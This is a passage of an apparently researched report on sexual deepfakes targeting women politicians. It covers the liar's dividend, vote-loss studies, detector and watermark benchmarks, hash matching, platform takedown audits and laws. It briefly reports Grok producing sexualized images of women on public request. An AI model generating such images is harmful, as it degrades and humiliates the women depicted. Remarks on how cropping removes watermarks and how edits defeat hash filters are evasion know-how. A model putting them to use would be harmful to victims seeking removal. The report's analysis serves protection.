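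In early 2024, Grohmann, Halle and Appel found in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material* that politicians benefited greatly from falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake. They showed 182 people, mostly students in Germany, a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Some participants then read a statement in which the politician called the clip a deepfake, and others read an apology. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they blamed a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

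That is a big difference, but nobody in the experiment saw the clip without a reply. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so some of the gap may exist because apologising hurt the politician, not because lying helped. Viewers' greater suspicion that the video had been manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the effect. The rest may be because a firm denial sounds more like leadership than an apology does. Grohmann and colleagues point out that participants in the American experiments were already somewhat familiar with half of the videos, which may have made the footage harder to deny. Their own participants mostly knew neither the politicians nor the scandals. Public awareness of deepfakes had also grown by 2024, and has grown much more since.

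Participants in these experiments could not check whether the politician was telling the truth, so they reacted to what the politician said and how plausible it sounded. A woman who truthfully says "that is fake" should therefore benefit at least as much as a liar. The benefit could be substantial against a rumour spread in words. But sexual deepfakes are often videos, and the evidence on whether denials work against video is mixed. Schiff and colleagues warn that politicians may find real deepfakes hard to rebut for this reason.

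Fact-checks help a candidate who truthfully calls an image fake more than they help a liar. Schiff and colleagues found some evidence that a fact-check can wipe out the liar's dividend, whereas a fact-check of a truthful denial supports the denial. This gives a candidate with proof another reason to take it to a journalist. Many voters will judge her own statement partly by her party. Barari and colleagues found that people often mistake genuine videos of their own party's politicians in a scandal for deepfakes. Her supporters may therefore believe her even without proof, while her opponents may take more persuading.

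The experiments bear only partly on the advice that the SDLP gave Hunter. Everyone in them had already heard the scandal, and a denial did better than silence. The party was worried about people who had not heard it, and the experiments cannot show how many of them a denial would reach or what they would think. A denial is also more awkward when the subject is sexual. A politician can deny slurring a speech without embarrassment, but a woman who denies appearing in a pornographic video has to talk about pornography.

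If many guilty politicians claim that genuine videos are fakes, voters may stop believing anyone who makes this claim, including women who are telling the truth. Nobody has shown this yet. Schiff and colleagues found no general loss of trust in the media after a false claim, and Grohmann and colleagues note that the effect of repeated claims is still unknown.

### Whether women lose more votes

Only one of these experiments showed sexual images of politicians of both sexes, and it found that participants punished men more than women, the opposite of what campaigners often assume. One possible reason is that viewers may suppose a naked male politician sent the picture to someone who did not want it, but that a woman is the victim of a leak. This explanation is a guess, but it fits what other research has found about sympathy.

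Eaton, Scott and colleagues, in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, showed each of 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia one AI-generated nude image of a Black, East Asian or white man or woman. Participants knew the person was not real, but the researchers asked them to imagine that someone had made the picture from a clothed photograph on social media and then shared it. On a five-point scale, participants rated the harm of making the image at 4.17 for a woman and 4.04 for a man, and the harm of sharing it at 4.22 and 4.07. These differences between women and men are statistically reliable but small. Participants blamed women and men about equally, and on average they assigned some blame even though the victims had done nothing to bring about the image.

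Male participants rated the harm from making the image at 3.98 and female participants at 4.23, a gap about twice as large as the one between male and female victims. Americans blamed victims more than British or Australian participants did. They also rated the harm from making the image lower for the Black woman (3.78) than for the East Asian woman (4.05) or the white woman (4.11). This pattern did not appear in Britain or Australia, though participants there may have guessed that the researchers were interested in race and answered more carefully. If American voters feel less sympathy for a Black candidate, they may also be less willing to excuse the image, but Eaton and colleagues asked about private people, not votes.

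The evidence so far does not support the claim that women lose more votes than men over a sexual fake. The experiments with real politicians do not settle the question. In Ireland the fakes hurt Harris and not McDonald, but the two were the subjects of different stories. The results for Pelosi and Buma were nearly identical, but the two differ in country and fame as well as sex. The explicit-image experiment counts against the claim, but it is one study of fictitious people, so the question is still open. The claim also concerns only votes. A man who loses as many votes as a woman over a fake is still less likely to have strangers ask him for sex in the street, as happened to Hunter.

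Women as a group would lose far more votes than men even if each fake did the same damage to a man as to a woman, because women are targeted much more often. In Shultz's audit of national parliaments, about 7.3 per cent of women and 0.23 per cent of men appeared as targets. If each of them lost two percentage points of the vote, the average loss across all members, targeted or not, would be about 0.15 points for women and 0.005 for men, roughly 32 times as much for women. If a fake cost a man twice as many votes as a woman, women would still lose about 16 times as much on average. The two-point loss is invented, and many politicians in the audit appeared only in search entries that no voter is likely to have seen, but the ratio does not depend on the size of the loss.

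The average loss of 0.15 points is not spread evenly. On these assumptions, 93 women in 100 would lose nothing and the other seven would lose two points each. Most of those seven would still win in a safe seat, but a much smaller loss would be enough to defeat a candidate in a seat with a margin like Hunter's 14 votes.

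## Tests of detection and removal

A fact-check can repair some of the damage from a fake image, but someone first has to establish that the image is fake. Someone also has to find the copies and get websites and apps to remove them. A tool built for one of these tasks is often useless for the others. Software that finds copies cannot determine whether the original was genuine, and a platform can delete an image without knowing how it was made.

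### How detectors work

Most detectors are classifiers, programs that sort things into categories. Developers train a neural network on many genuine and fake images until it gives the fakes higher scores than the genuine ones. The detector then gives each new image a score between 0 and 1 and labels it fake if the score passes a threshold, often 0.5. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine photographs.

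Researchers often compare detectors by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine image. AUC does not depend on the threshold used to label an image fake. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100 per cent, and random guessing gives 50 per cent.

Many classifiers rely on faint statistical traces that image generators leave in a picture's fine texture. These traces differ between generators, so a detector may miss fakes from a generator its developers had no examples from. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested six detectors on 10,866 images that users of X had identified as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, and on as many genuine photographs with false captions. One specialised detector caught 75 per cent of the fakes from early 2023 but only 39 per cent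 of those from late 2025. Another's detection rate fell from 71 to 42 per cent. The share of genuine photographs wrongly flagged hardly changed. The researchers did not retrain the detectors, so a company that updates its product every month may do better.

Social media and messaging apps also compress pictures to save data, which discards much of the fine texture that detectors depend on. Pirogov and Artemev made more than 500,000 high-quality deepfakes for *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025). Fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 60 per cent, and ordinary JPEG compression could lower the results significantly.

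Partial edits are hard to detect because most of the image is still a real photograph. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 AI-edited images with the originals. For 17 of the 20, most of the 24 detectors tested classed both versions as genuine. In one case someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to make it look as if a fire hazard was gone, and no detector told the two versions apart. A nudifier also usually keeps the original face and background, so its output may be hard to detect for the same reason. This is an inference, because the benchmark used images that people had passed off as evidence of public events, not sexual images.

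Even a perfect AI detector can miss a cheapfake, such as a genuine clip with a false caption. If the video of Cara Hunter was an unaltered, falsely captioned clip of another woman, a detector would have correctly labelled it "genuine", and her opponents could have quoted that result against her. Of the misleading images in posts that X users corrected, Chrysidis and colleagues classed 60 per cent as genuine pictures with a false description and only 16 per cent as AI-generated.

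### Results on fakes that really circulated

Developers used to test detectors mainly on fakes made in laboratories, where they often scored very well. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) instead used material that people had shared on social media or submitted to a detection service in 2024, including 45 hours of video and 1,975 images. The AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50 per cent for video and 45 per cent for images compared with earlier tests, which leaves a detector that had scored in the nineties little better than chance. Commercial detectors did better, but according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) none reached 90 per cent accuracy, and forensic analysts did better still.

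Some of the gap between free and commercial tools came from how the free ones were trained. On the same collection, the best commercial detector was right 82 per cent of the time, while three open-source detectors were right 61 to 69 per cent of the time, even after further training on it. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) tuned the training of one simple open model more carefully and reached 81 per cent. This is encouraging for newsrooms that cannot afford a commercial service, though a detector trained on part of a collection has an advantage when tested on the rest.

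The test most relevant to politics is *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which ran detectors on 232 images and 173 videos, mostly of American politics, that had circulated between 2018 and September 2025. The best academic detectors had an AUC of about 75 per cent for images and 74 per cent for video. Of nine commercial image detectors, the most accurate was right 93.5 per cent of the time, but four were right less than 65 per cent of the time. Several companies advertised accuracy of 98 or 99 per cent.

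Even these figures overstate how well the tools work, because most items in the collection were fakes. A program that called every image fake would have been right about 86 per cent of the time, and only four of the nine commercial tools beat that. For video, the same approach would have been right about 81 per cent of the time, and none of the three commercial tools did better. The collection does not focus on sexual material, which Lin and colleagues note may spread through other channels.

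Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting 600 fakes and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects, and by reporting separately how many fakes each detector caught and how many photographs it wrongly flagged:

| Type of detector | Fakes caught | Photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers (average of ten) | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| AI models adapted for forensic work (average of six) | 38.7% | 17.8% |
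| General-purpose AI models (average of eight) | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Best overall, Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% |

On 222 of the 600 fakes, at least three-quarters of the detectors were wrong. All ten image classifiers did worse than they had on older collections. One had averaged 95 per cent on the older collections, with fakes and photographs weighted equally, but scored 61 per cent in this test.

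General-purpose models may do better partly because they can use information about current events. One flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire. Such information helps much less with sexual fakes, which show supposedly private scenes that no newspaper would have covered.

### How well people do

How well people detect AI-generated images depends heavily on which images researchers choose. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted images from a set of 120 difficult cases, looking at each for about seven seconds, and were right 54 per cent of the time. Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) recognised 76 per cent of AI images and 74 per cent of photographs. Before the researchers excluded some results, accuracy on single AI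 images ranged from 32 per cent to 99 per cent, with the highest for a full-body picture with obvious errors. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a large international study of images, audio and text in which people often did no better than chance.

In March 2026 the British consumer group Which? (2026) showed 514 adults three clips each from a set of two genuine and two fake videos. Seventy per cent failed to sort all three correctly, compared with the seven in eight expected from guessing. If the clips were equally hard, people were right about each one roughly two-thirds of the time.

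These participants knew that some of the pictures were fake, but a voter who receives a clip in a family chat may not think to question it. She may also know the candidate, which could help her notice a wrong tattoo or voice. None of these studies tested people on sexual images of someone they knew.

### Why a good detector raises false alarms

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes will produce mostly false alarms if fakes are rare enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform checks a million images a day, of which 1,000 are fakes. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine images, far better than any detector performed in Yu and colleagues' test. Each day it would flag 950 fakes and 9,990 genuine images.

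Suppose a platform receives a million images a day, of which 1,000 are fake, and its detector catches 95 per cent of the fakes but also flags 1 per cent of the genuine images. It will flag 950 fakes and 9,990 genuine images, so fewer than 9 per cent of the flagged images will be fake. The platform can pay people to check nearly 11,000 images a day, or delete them all automatically and remove more than ten genuine images for every fake.

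The same detector would be much more useful to a journalist with a single suspicious image. If half of such images are fake, then out of 200 the detector would flag 95 fakes and one genuine photograph, so about 99 per cent of its flags would be right.

A result of "genuine" is much less reliable with current detectors. Among the same 200 images, the best detector in Yu and colleagues' test would pass 40 fakes and about 98 real photographs, so 29 per cent of the images it passed would be fake. A candidate who submits a faked picture to clear her name could easily get the wrong answer, which would be hard to explain. She should treat a flag as useful support for her claim, but a pass as almost no evidence that the picture is real.

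### Labels and watermarks

Companies that run image generators can also mark their output deliberately. A provenance label is a signed record, attached to a file, of the device or program that made the file and any later edits. Content Credentials is the best-known standard. A watermark is part of the picture itself, either a visible logo or a hidden pattern that the company's software can read. Labels are easier to lose than watermarks because a screenshot copies the picture but not the record.

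Cropping can also remove visible watermarks. Yu and colleagues cropped some posts to leave only the picture. In 12 of them, this removed both a sign that AI had made the image and the text making a claim about it, and the share of these fakes that the general-purpose models caught fell by 45 percentage points. One model rejected a picture of a train because of a video generator's watermark, then classed the cropped version as plausible news footage.

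A company can watermark every image its own computers generate, but someone who downloads an openly available model can run it on their own machine with software that adds no mark. The tens of thousands of models adapted to produce a particular person's likeness can be downloaded this way, so watermarking is weakest where much of the sexual material comes from. Lin and colleagues also warn that when a platform labels some fakes, its users may trust everything without a label.

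Labels may be more useful for showing that a picture is real. If a campaign signs its photographs when it publishes them, it can later prove that the clothed version of a picture came first. This would be good evidence against a nudified copy, though not against a scene that a model invented.

Platforms seem to rely little on labels. Under EU law they must file a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) analyses the statements that concern synthetic media. About 130 million of them reported a removal, and reports of labelling were much rarer. The statements are self-reported and don't show how much synthetic media there was or whether it was the reason for the removal. The fakes that Which? found on services run by Meta, Facebook's parent company, were all unlabelled, and Meta took them down after the group reported them.

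### Finding copies

Hash matching finds copies of an image that somebody has already identified. Software reduces the picture to a short fingerprint, called a hash. In a simple version, it shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 grey squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than the average. Saving the picture at a lower quality barely changes these 64 values, so the software reports a match if two hashes differ in only a few of them. The hashes that platforms use are more elaborate but work on the same principle.

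StopNCII, a service for adults run from Britain, lets a person choose an intimate image on her own phone or computer, which calculates a hash of it. Only the hash leaves her device, and participating platforms compare it with what their users upload. She does not have to show the picture to anyone or prove that it is fake. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs a similar service, *Take It Down*, for images taken before the person was 18. The service is separate from the US law of the same name.

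Hash matching is less likely than a classifier to raise false alarms because it looks for particular pictures rather than a kind of picture. But enough editing changes the hash, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, point out that people can get edited copies past the filter. A platform can allow more differences between hashes, but then it will start to match unrelated pictures.

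Generative AI causes a bigger problem because a man whose fake is blocked by a filter can make another from the same portrait within minutes. The new one has a different pose and background, so its hash is not on any list. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes this cycle, in which people regenerate, change and repost intimate fakes after each removal. The US takedown duty doesn't interrupt the cycle. According to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), platforms must make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies", and a new image is not an identical copy.

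The woman also needs a copy of the image to create a hash, so the scheme cannot help someone who does not know that a fake is circulating. Sites that specialise in such material have little reason to join.

Hash matching cannot work on the servers of current encrypted apps such as WhatsApp. The servers carry only encrypted data, which is different each time someone sends the same picture, so it cannot be matched against a list of known hashes. The app could check pictures on the phone before encrypting them, but then it would be inspecting private messages, which encryption is supposed to prevent. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* (2026) notes that much of this material circulates in private groups with disappearing messages, where the victim cannot see it.

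### The audit of X

Li and colleagues tested X's reporting system in 2024, before any US federal law required platforms to remove intimate images. They used AI to make 50 realistic nude pictures of people who did not exist and posted them on X from accounts they had set up. They reported 25 as non-consensual nudity, which X's own rules prohibit, and 25 as copyright violations, which US law requires platforms to remove promptly.

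X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the other 25 within three weeks and did not penalize the accounts that had posted them. The researchers note that attention to a post usually peaks within about 30 hours, long before the three weeks were up.

The difference of 25 to zero is not due to chance. But the audit covered one platform at one time and used pictures of unknown people that hardly anyone saw. X might have acted faster on a fake of a famous politician. Copyright is also not much use to most women targeted by such fakes. The copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, so a candidate may not own the copyright in her campaign portrait. Whoever files the complaint must also give a full name and address.

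In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), the lead researcher concludes that legal pressure gets images removed and platform goodwill does not. The audit supports the claim about goodwill better than the claim about legal pressure. Copyright owners have had decades to make complaints routine and to sue companies that ignore those complaints, so a new law about intimate images may not get the same response at first.

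### Since the US duty began

The US takedown duty, which gives platforms 48 hours to act on a valid request, took effect on 19 May 2026. Tests so far have mostly examined the reporting forms. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, checked 16 platforms and app stores three times between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline it had found a way to report a sexual deepfake on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and on Bluesky only people with an account could make a report. Indicator did not submit any images, so it did not test whether the forms worked.

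For *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, June 2026), the researchers went through the reporting process as users on seven services, including Facebook, TikTok, X and Google Search. They found the procedures unclear and laborious, and definitions differed between companies. Most of the services keep reported material visible while they review it, and some responses hide it only from the person who reported it. Hiding it this way could lead a politician to think a fake had been removed when voters could still see it.

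Interviews suggest that the forms matter. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people about reporting intimate images, fake or genuine, and heard about inconsistent answers and forms that did not fit what had happened. The interviews took place before the duty took effect, and people whose reports went smoothly may have had less reason to volunteer.

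Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2024 audit under the new rules. A repeat would also be harder to run, because the law protects identifiable people and the people in the test images did not exist. Researchers could use pictures of real volunteers, but a volunteer who had agreed to the picture could not truthfully report it as non-consensual. They could instead follow a group of real complaints, with the women's permission, and record when each image disappeared and whether it came back. The companies already have much of this information, but Harlan and colleagues note that the law does not require them to publish how many intimate images they remove.

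### Search results for pages that no longer exist

A search engine can keep listing a page after it is gone. In June 2026 authorities seized a large site that hosted deepfakes, and Shultz used the seizure as a test during his July audit of national parliaments. More than a month after the site closed, he still found 47 records from it through Google.

The audit of the European Parliament in late September produced a similar result. Shultz and colleagues found entries from seized sites for 26 members, and ten of those members had entries from the site seized in June, more than three months earlier. An ordinary user might not see all of these entries, or might have to scroll far to reach them.

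The leftover result is still a problem for a politician if it shows her name beside the name of a pornographic site. Someone who clicks on it cannot see the picture or learn that it was fake. European data protection law lets her request removal, but only one address at a time, so she has to know that each result exists. Shultz and colleagues propose that search engines delete every result for a site as soon as the authorities seize it. This seems easy compared with the other tasks, because nobody has to judge individual images.

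### Fakes that deceive nobody

Even a perfect detector would do little for a woman when a user of X publicly asks Grok to make a sexualized picture of her. The request usually appears directly above the picture, so anyone reading the thread already knows that it is fake, and the picture harms her whether or not people believe it. Removing it would at least keep more people from seeing it.

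## Laws: what is prohibited and what platforms must do

When Cara Hunter reported the video in April 2022, police told her that nobody had committed a crime. Several countries now punish people who share sexual fakes, and some also ban the tools used to make them or require platforms to take the fakes down. Nearly all of these laws cover only pictures and video, so they don't apply to someone who invents an affair and describes it only in words, as the libelle writers mostly did. A woman slandered that way still has to rely on defamation law or, in parts of Latin America, on laws against political violence.

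### Sharing and making

In the United States, President Trump signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) on 19 May 2025, and its criminal part took effect the same day. The Act bans knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person online, whether the image is genuine or a "digital forgery". For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that:

- she did not consent to its publication;
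- she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher meant to harm her, or did harm her.

Harm can be psychological, financial or reputational, so a man who posts a fake as a joke can be guilty even if he did not mean to harm the woman. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for publishing a fake and 18 months for threatening to publish one. Making a fake and keeping it private is not an offence under the Act.

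The Act does not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that a court might decide that sending a picture to one person in a direct message does not count. The video of Hunter spread largely through private messages, so the law might not cover many of the people who passed on a similar clip in an American election. Posting it to a group chat with hundreds of members would be easier to prosecute.

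British lawmakers have gone further. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence in England and Wales to share or threaten to share an intimate image, including a fake, without consent. The basic offence requires no bad motive, but the maximum sentence rises to two years if the sharer wanted to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification. A 2025 law then made it an offence there to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. IBTimes UK's *New UK Law Requires Tech Platforms to Remove Revenge Porn* reports that the creation offence took effect on 6 February 2026 and carries a potentially unlimited fine, while the law firm JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* dates the offence to January. It applies even if nobody but the maker ever sees the fake, which settles Öhman's hard case in law, though not in philosophy.

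Other countries have drawn the line in different places:

| Place | Conduct covered | Longest prison term | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Publishing online | 2 years | May 2025 |
| England and Wales | Sharing or threatening to share | 2 years | January 2024 |
| France | Sharing a sexual montage or AI-made equivalent | 3 years if online | May 2024 |
| Australia | Sending sexual material by phone or internet | 6 years, or 7 if the sender also made it | September 2024 |
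| South Korea | Making or sharing | 7 years | October 2024 |
| South Korea | Possessing or viewing | 3 years | October 2024 |
| Italy | Distributing deceptive AI-made images, video or voices | 5 years | October 2025 |

Italy's offence, article 612-quater of its criminal code, is based on the view that fakes do harm by deceiving people. It covers only fakes that could be mistaken for genuine and that cause unjust harm, so a clearly labelled fake may be legal to share. In France, a person who shares a non-sexual deepfake can escape liability if it is obviously artificial or labelled, but the article on sexual montages has no such exception. South Korea's parliament dropped a requirement that the maker intended to distribute the fake, which prosecutors had found hard to prove. In Australia, the sender is guilty if they knew that the person depicted did not consent or were reckless about whether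 that person consented.

Italian prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, as Shultz noted, but article 612-quater makes an exception when someone targets a public authority because of her official functions. They could perhaps act on a fake of Giorgia Meloni without a complaint from her, if they regard it as an attack on her as prime minister. A journalist, or a candidate not yet in office, would still have to complain. The American and British offences do not require a complaint, but police are unlikely to hear of most fakes without one.

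EU Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, sets a minimum standard for most of Europe, which member states must write into national law by 14 June 2027. They must make it a crime to publish a manipulated image that makes someone appear to take part in sexually explicit activities, if she did not consent and the publication is likely to cause her serious harm. The maximum sentence must be at least a year in prison. The directive does not cover making a fake without publishing it, and a faked nude in an ordinary pose may not count as an "activity". Targeting someone because she is a public representative, a journalist or a human rights defender is an aggravating factor. Few of the other laws treat an attack on a politician as potentially more serious than the same attack on someone else.

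The definitions also affect which cheapfakes the laws cover. The American definition includes images made with ordinary editing software as well as AI, but the identifiable woman must appear at least partly in the image. If the video of Hunter was an unaltered clip of a lookalike with a false caption, it would probably not count as a forgery of her, because she is not in it. English law covers an image that "appears to show" a person in an intimate state, which fits a mislabelled lookalike better. Italy's offence requires AI, so it would not cover the clip.

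Much of what users asked Grok for may also fall outside these laws, because most requests stopped short of complete nudity. The American definition of an intimate image requires exposed genitals or nipples, or sexually explicit conduct, so a picture of a politician in a bikini does not qualify. Legislators may have been right not to jail people for pictures of presidents in swimwear, but the same limit excludes degrading pictures of women that are clearly not satire.

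### What platforms must do

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a platform to remove an intimate image published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The woman, or someone she authorises, must sign the request, identify where the image is, state in good faith that it was published without her consent, and give contact details. The duty applies to websites and apps that mainly host what their users post, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email is exempt. The Act's definition of a platform mentions "messages" but does not specify whether encrypted apps like WhatsApp are included, and it does not mention search engines.

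The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty, including against nonprofit organisations that it cannot normally regulate. The Act treats a failure to "reasonably comply" as an unfair or deceptive business practice, which can lead to fines.

It is not certain that the removal duty covers fakes. The criminal part of the Act refers separately to "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the removal part mentions only the first. The Congressional Research Service explains that a court could infer that Congress left forgeries out of the removal duty. A court could also decide that they are included, because the Act defines a forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. The second reading seems better, given that the Act's full name refers to "technological deepfakes", and platforms have behaved as if it is correct. A platform could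 still argue the first reading against the FTC. It might also claim protection from Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from many claims over what their users post, because the new Act doesn't say which law prevails.

Britain's version is in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* and took effect on 29 June 2026. It also sets a deadline of 48 hours from a report by the woman or someone acting for her, but it differs in several ways. It expressly covers search services, which must stop people from finding the image through them. It extends to content that the company has identified as "substantially the same", so a cropped or recompressed copy should count, though a new fake made from the same portrait probably would not. A company does not have to act if it considers that the content is not an intimate image shared without consent, or that the person reporting it is not the person shown.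 Anyone who has made a report also gets a faster complaints procedure.

British companies must run "proportionate systems and processes" designed to meet the deadline, so missing it once does not necessarily break the law. Ofcom, the British regulator, can fine a company that fails in its duties up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Ignoring a formal Ofcom decision about intimate images is a crime for which a company's executives could go to prison, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley in *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026).

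Ofcom has not yet given companies its final advice on how to comply. In September, Ofcom (2026) promised to consult by the end of the year on changing its codes of practice to reflect the new deadline. *Ofcom consults on forcing tech firms to remove non-consensual intimate images* (Ferguson, 2026) reported on 25 November that the consultation had opened. Meanwhile, Ofcom expected platforms to have hash matching in place by 30 September, or to prove they could limit the spread of such images equally well by other means.

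British ministers may also set up an official register of intimate images. A woman could then report a picture once, and many services would remove it and any copies uploaded later. Ministers can designate "trusted flaggers", organisations that help companies judge which images count, and set penalties of up to £3 million, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). A register would suit politicians well, because fakes of them tend to appear on many sites at once. But, as with any hash system, someone would have to find the picture first.

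The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content and to handle reports in a timely way, but it sets no fixed deadline, so this could mean hours or weeks. The largest platforms and search engines must also assess the risks they create, including gender-based violence and harm to public debate. Shultz and colleagues object that the 200 sites in their audit are too small for this second duty to apply, and that many operate from outside the EU. A shorter deadline would not change much there, because sites that exist to publish sexual fakes are unlikely to obey the current rule or a stricter one. It would help more with the copies on X or Facebook, which voters are more likely to see.

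Even 48 hours can be too long for a candidate, because attention to a post usually peaks sooner. Hanna Basha, a lawyer who has represented a victim of intimate image abuse, asked why the British deadline was not 24 hours, or 12. Australia's online safety regulator can order a platform to remove an intimate image within 24 hours, but that period begins when the regulator issues its notice, not when the woman reports the image.

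### Banning the tools

The EU has banned nudifiers since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act, under which companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. The Act does not generally apply to people who use AI for private purposes, so it affects the businesses behind the apps more than their customers.

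Before the ban took effect, Shultz and colleagues called for it to cover the gateway pages that lead to nudifiers and the misuse of models that anyone can download. Both gaps matter for politicians. Members of the European Parliament were more likely to have a gateway page than a live fake image, and thousands of people may already have copied a sexual model by the time its developer stops offering it.

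In Britain, it has been a crime since 29 June 2026 to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a nudifier, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers programs, files and online services. A tool counts if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would consider that the accused made or supplied it for creating fake intimate images. A seller therefore cannot avoid liability just by describing the product as a tool for fashion designers. Someone who adapts a general image model to produce sexual pictures of one actress could also be guilty.

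Large companies have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from creating such images without consent. For a general-purpose chatbot like Grok, a court would probably have to decide whether the company had taken those steps. Hosting companies are not liable for a user's nudifier if they didn't know about it and remove it promptly once they find out. If a company commits the offence, directors who agreed to it or knowingly allowed it are guilty too.

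According to Osborne Clarke, a chatbot falls outside the Online Safety Act if it lets users talk only to the chatbot itself, does not search several websites or databases, and does not generate pornography. Ministers now have the power to close this gap by regulation. They also announced in January 2026 that creating and requesting fake intimate images would become priority offences. Hanson and Levitt (2026), two ministers, confirmed this in a letter to a fellow peer. Once these are priority offences, platforms must try to prevent such material from appearing, as well as remove it after a complaint.

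### Suing the maker

Under criminal law, the state decides whether to prosecute. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the woman herself sue. She could bring a federal case against anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake of her, asked for and received one, or held one intending to share it. She would have to show that the person knew she had not consented or recklessly ignored whether she had. Labelling the image as fake would be no defence. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and she would have ten years to sue from when she discovered the image. These details come from *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) by Semblen, a website that tracks where members of Congress stand. The bill would also allow a woman to sue under a pseudonym, which could help a councillor who doesn't want to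 spread the story further.

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026, but the House of Representatives had not voted on it by 2 December. In November Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). If the House does not vote before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start again in the next one. Another bill, which the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced in June, would require platforms to remove AI-made imitations of people who have not licensed them, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

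Denmark's government proposed a similar right over one's likeness in 2025. The proposal would change copyright law so that people could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice, with an exception for parody and satire. It would cover much more than sexual material, including the advertisements that use journalists' faces. A candidate would hold this right herself, even if a photographer held the copyright in her campaign portrait.

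Data protection law already gives Europeans something close to this. Shultz and colleagues argue that a sexual deepfake of an identifiable politician breaks the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, because nobody has a lawful basis for processing her personal data this way. They say the same about a gateway page that combines her biography, photograph and social media links. They blame the law's failure on enforcement, which is difficult because the operators are often anonymous or abroad. Foreign companies are supposed to appoint a representative in the EU, but authorities can rarely make them do so. A right to sue has the same weakness when the defendant cannot be found. Rana Ayyub, for example, would have had nobody to sue, however strong her claim.

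### Politicians, satire and public concern

Politicians have to put up with more than private people, and some of the new laws reflect that. American prosecutors must prove that what an image shows is "not a matter of public concern". The Congressional Research Service traces the phrase to Supreme Court decisions that give extra protection to speech, even offensive speech, on political or social questions or subjects of legitimate news interest.

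A publisher of genuine images could successfully argue that publishing them served the public interest. Katie Hill resigned from Congress in 2019 after news outlets published nude photographs of her without her consent. She sued the publisher of the Daily Mail, but a Los Angeles judge dismissed her claim in 2021, reasoning that the photographs bore on her character and fitness for office. The judge applied California law, and another court might disagree.

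The public-concern argument is much weaker for a fake, because voters may learn something about what a politician did from a genuine photograph but not from an invented one. A defendant might answer that the subject of the picture, such as an alleged affair with a staff member, is of public concern even though the picture is false. If courts accepted this, a forger could protect himself by choosing a more scandalous story. That perverse result is unlikely, because the law requires the image to be a forgery.

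The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no explicit exception for satire, but its definition of a forgery leaves room for some because it covers only images that a reasonable person, looking at the whole image, could not tell from genuine ones. This excludes cartoons like Rowlandson's and obviously crude photomontages. A visible label might also exclude a realistic image, although no court has settled this. That would suit the deception account, but it would leave a woman humiliated by a labelled fake without a criminal remedy. English law has no public concern test. A person who creates or shares a fake without any of the worse motives can try to prove a reasonable excuse, and a satirist would presumably have to do so.

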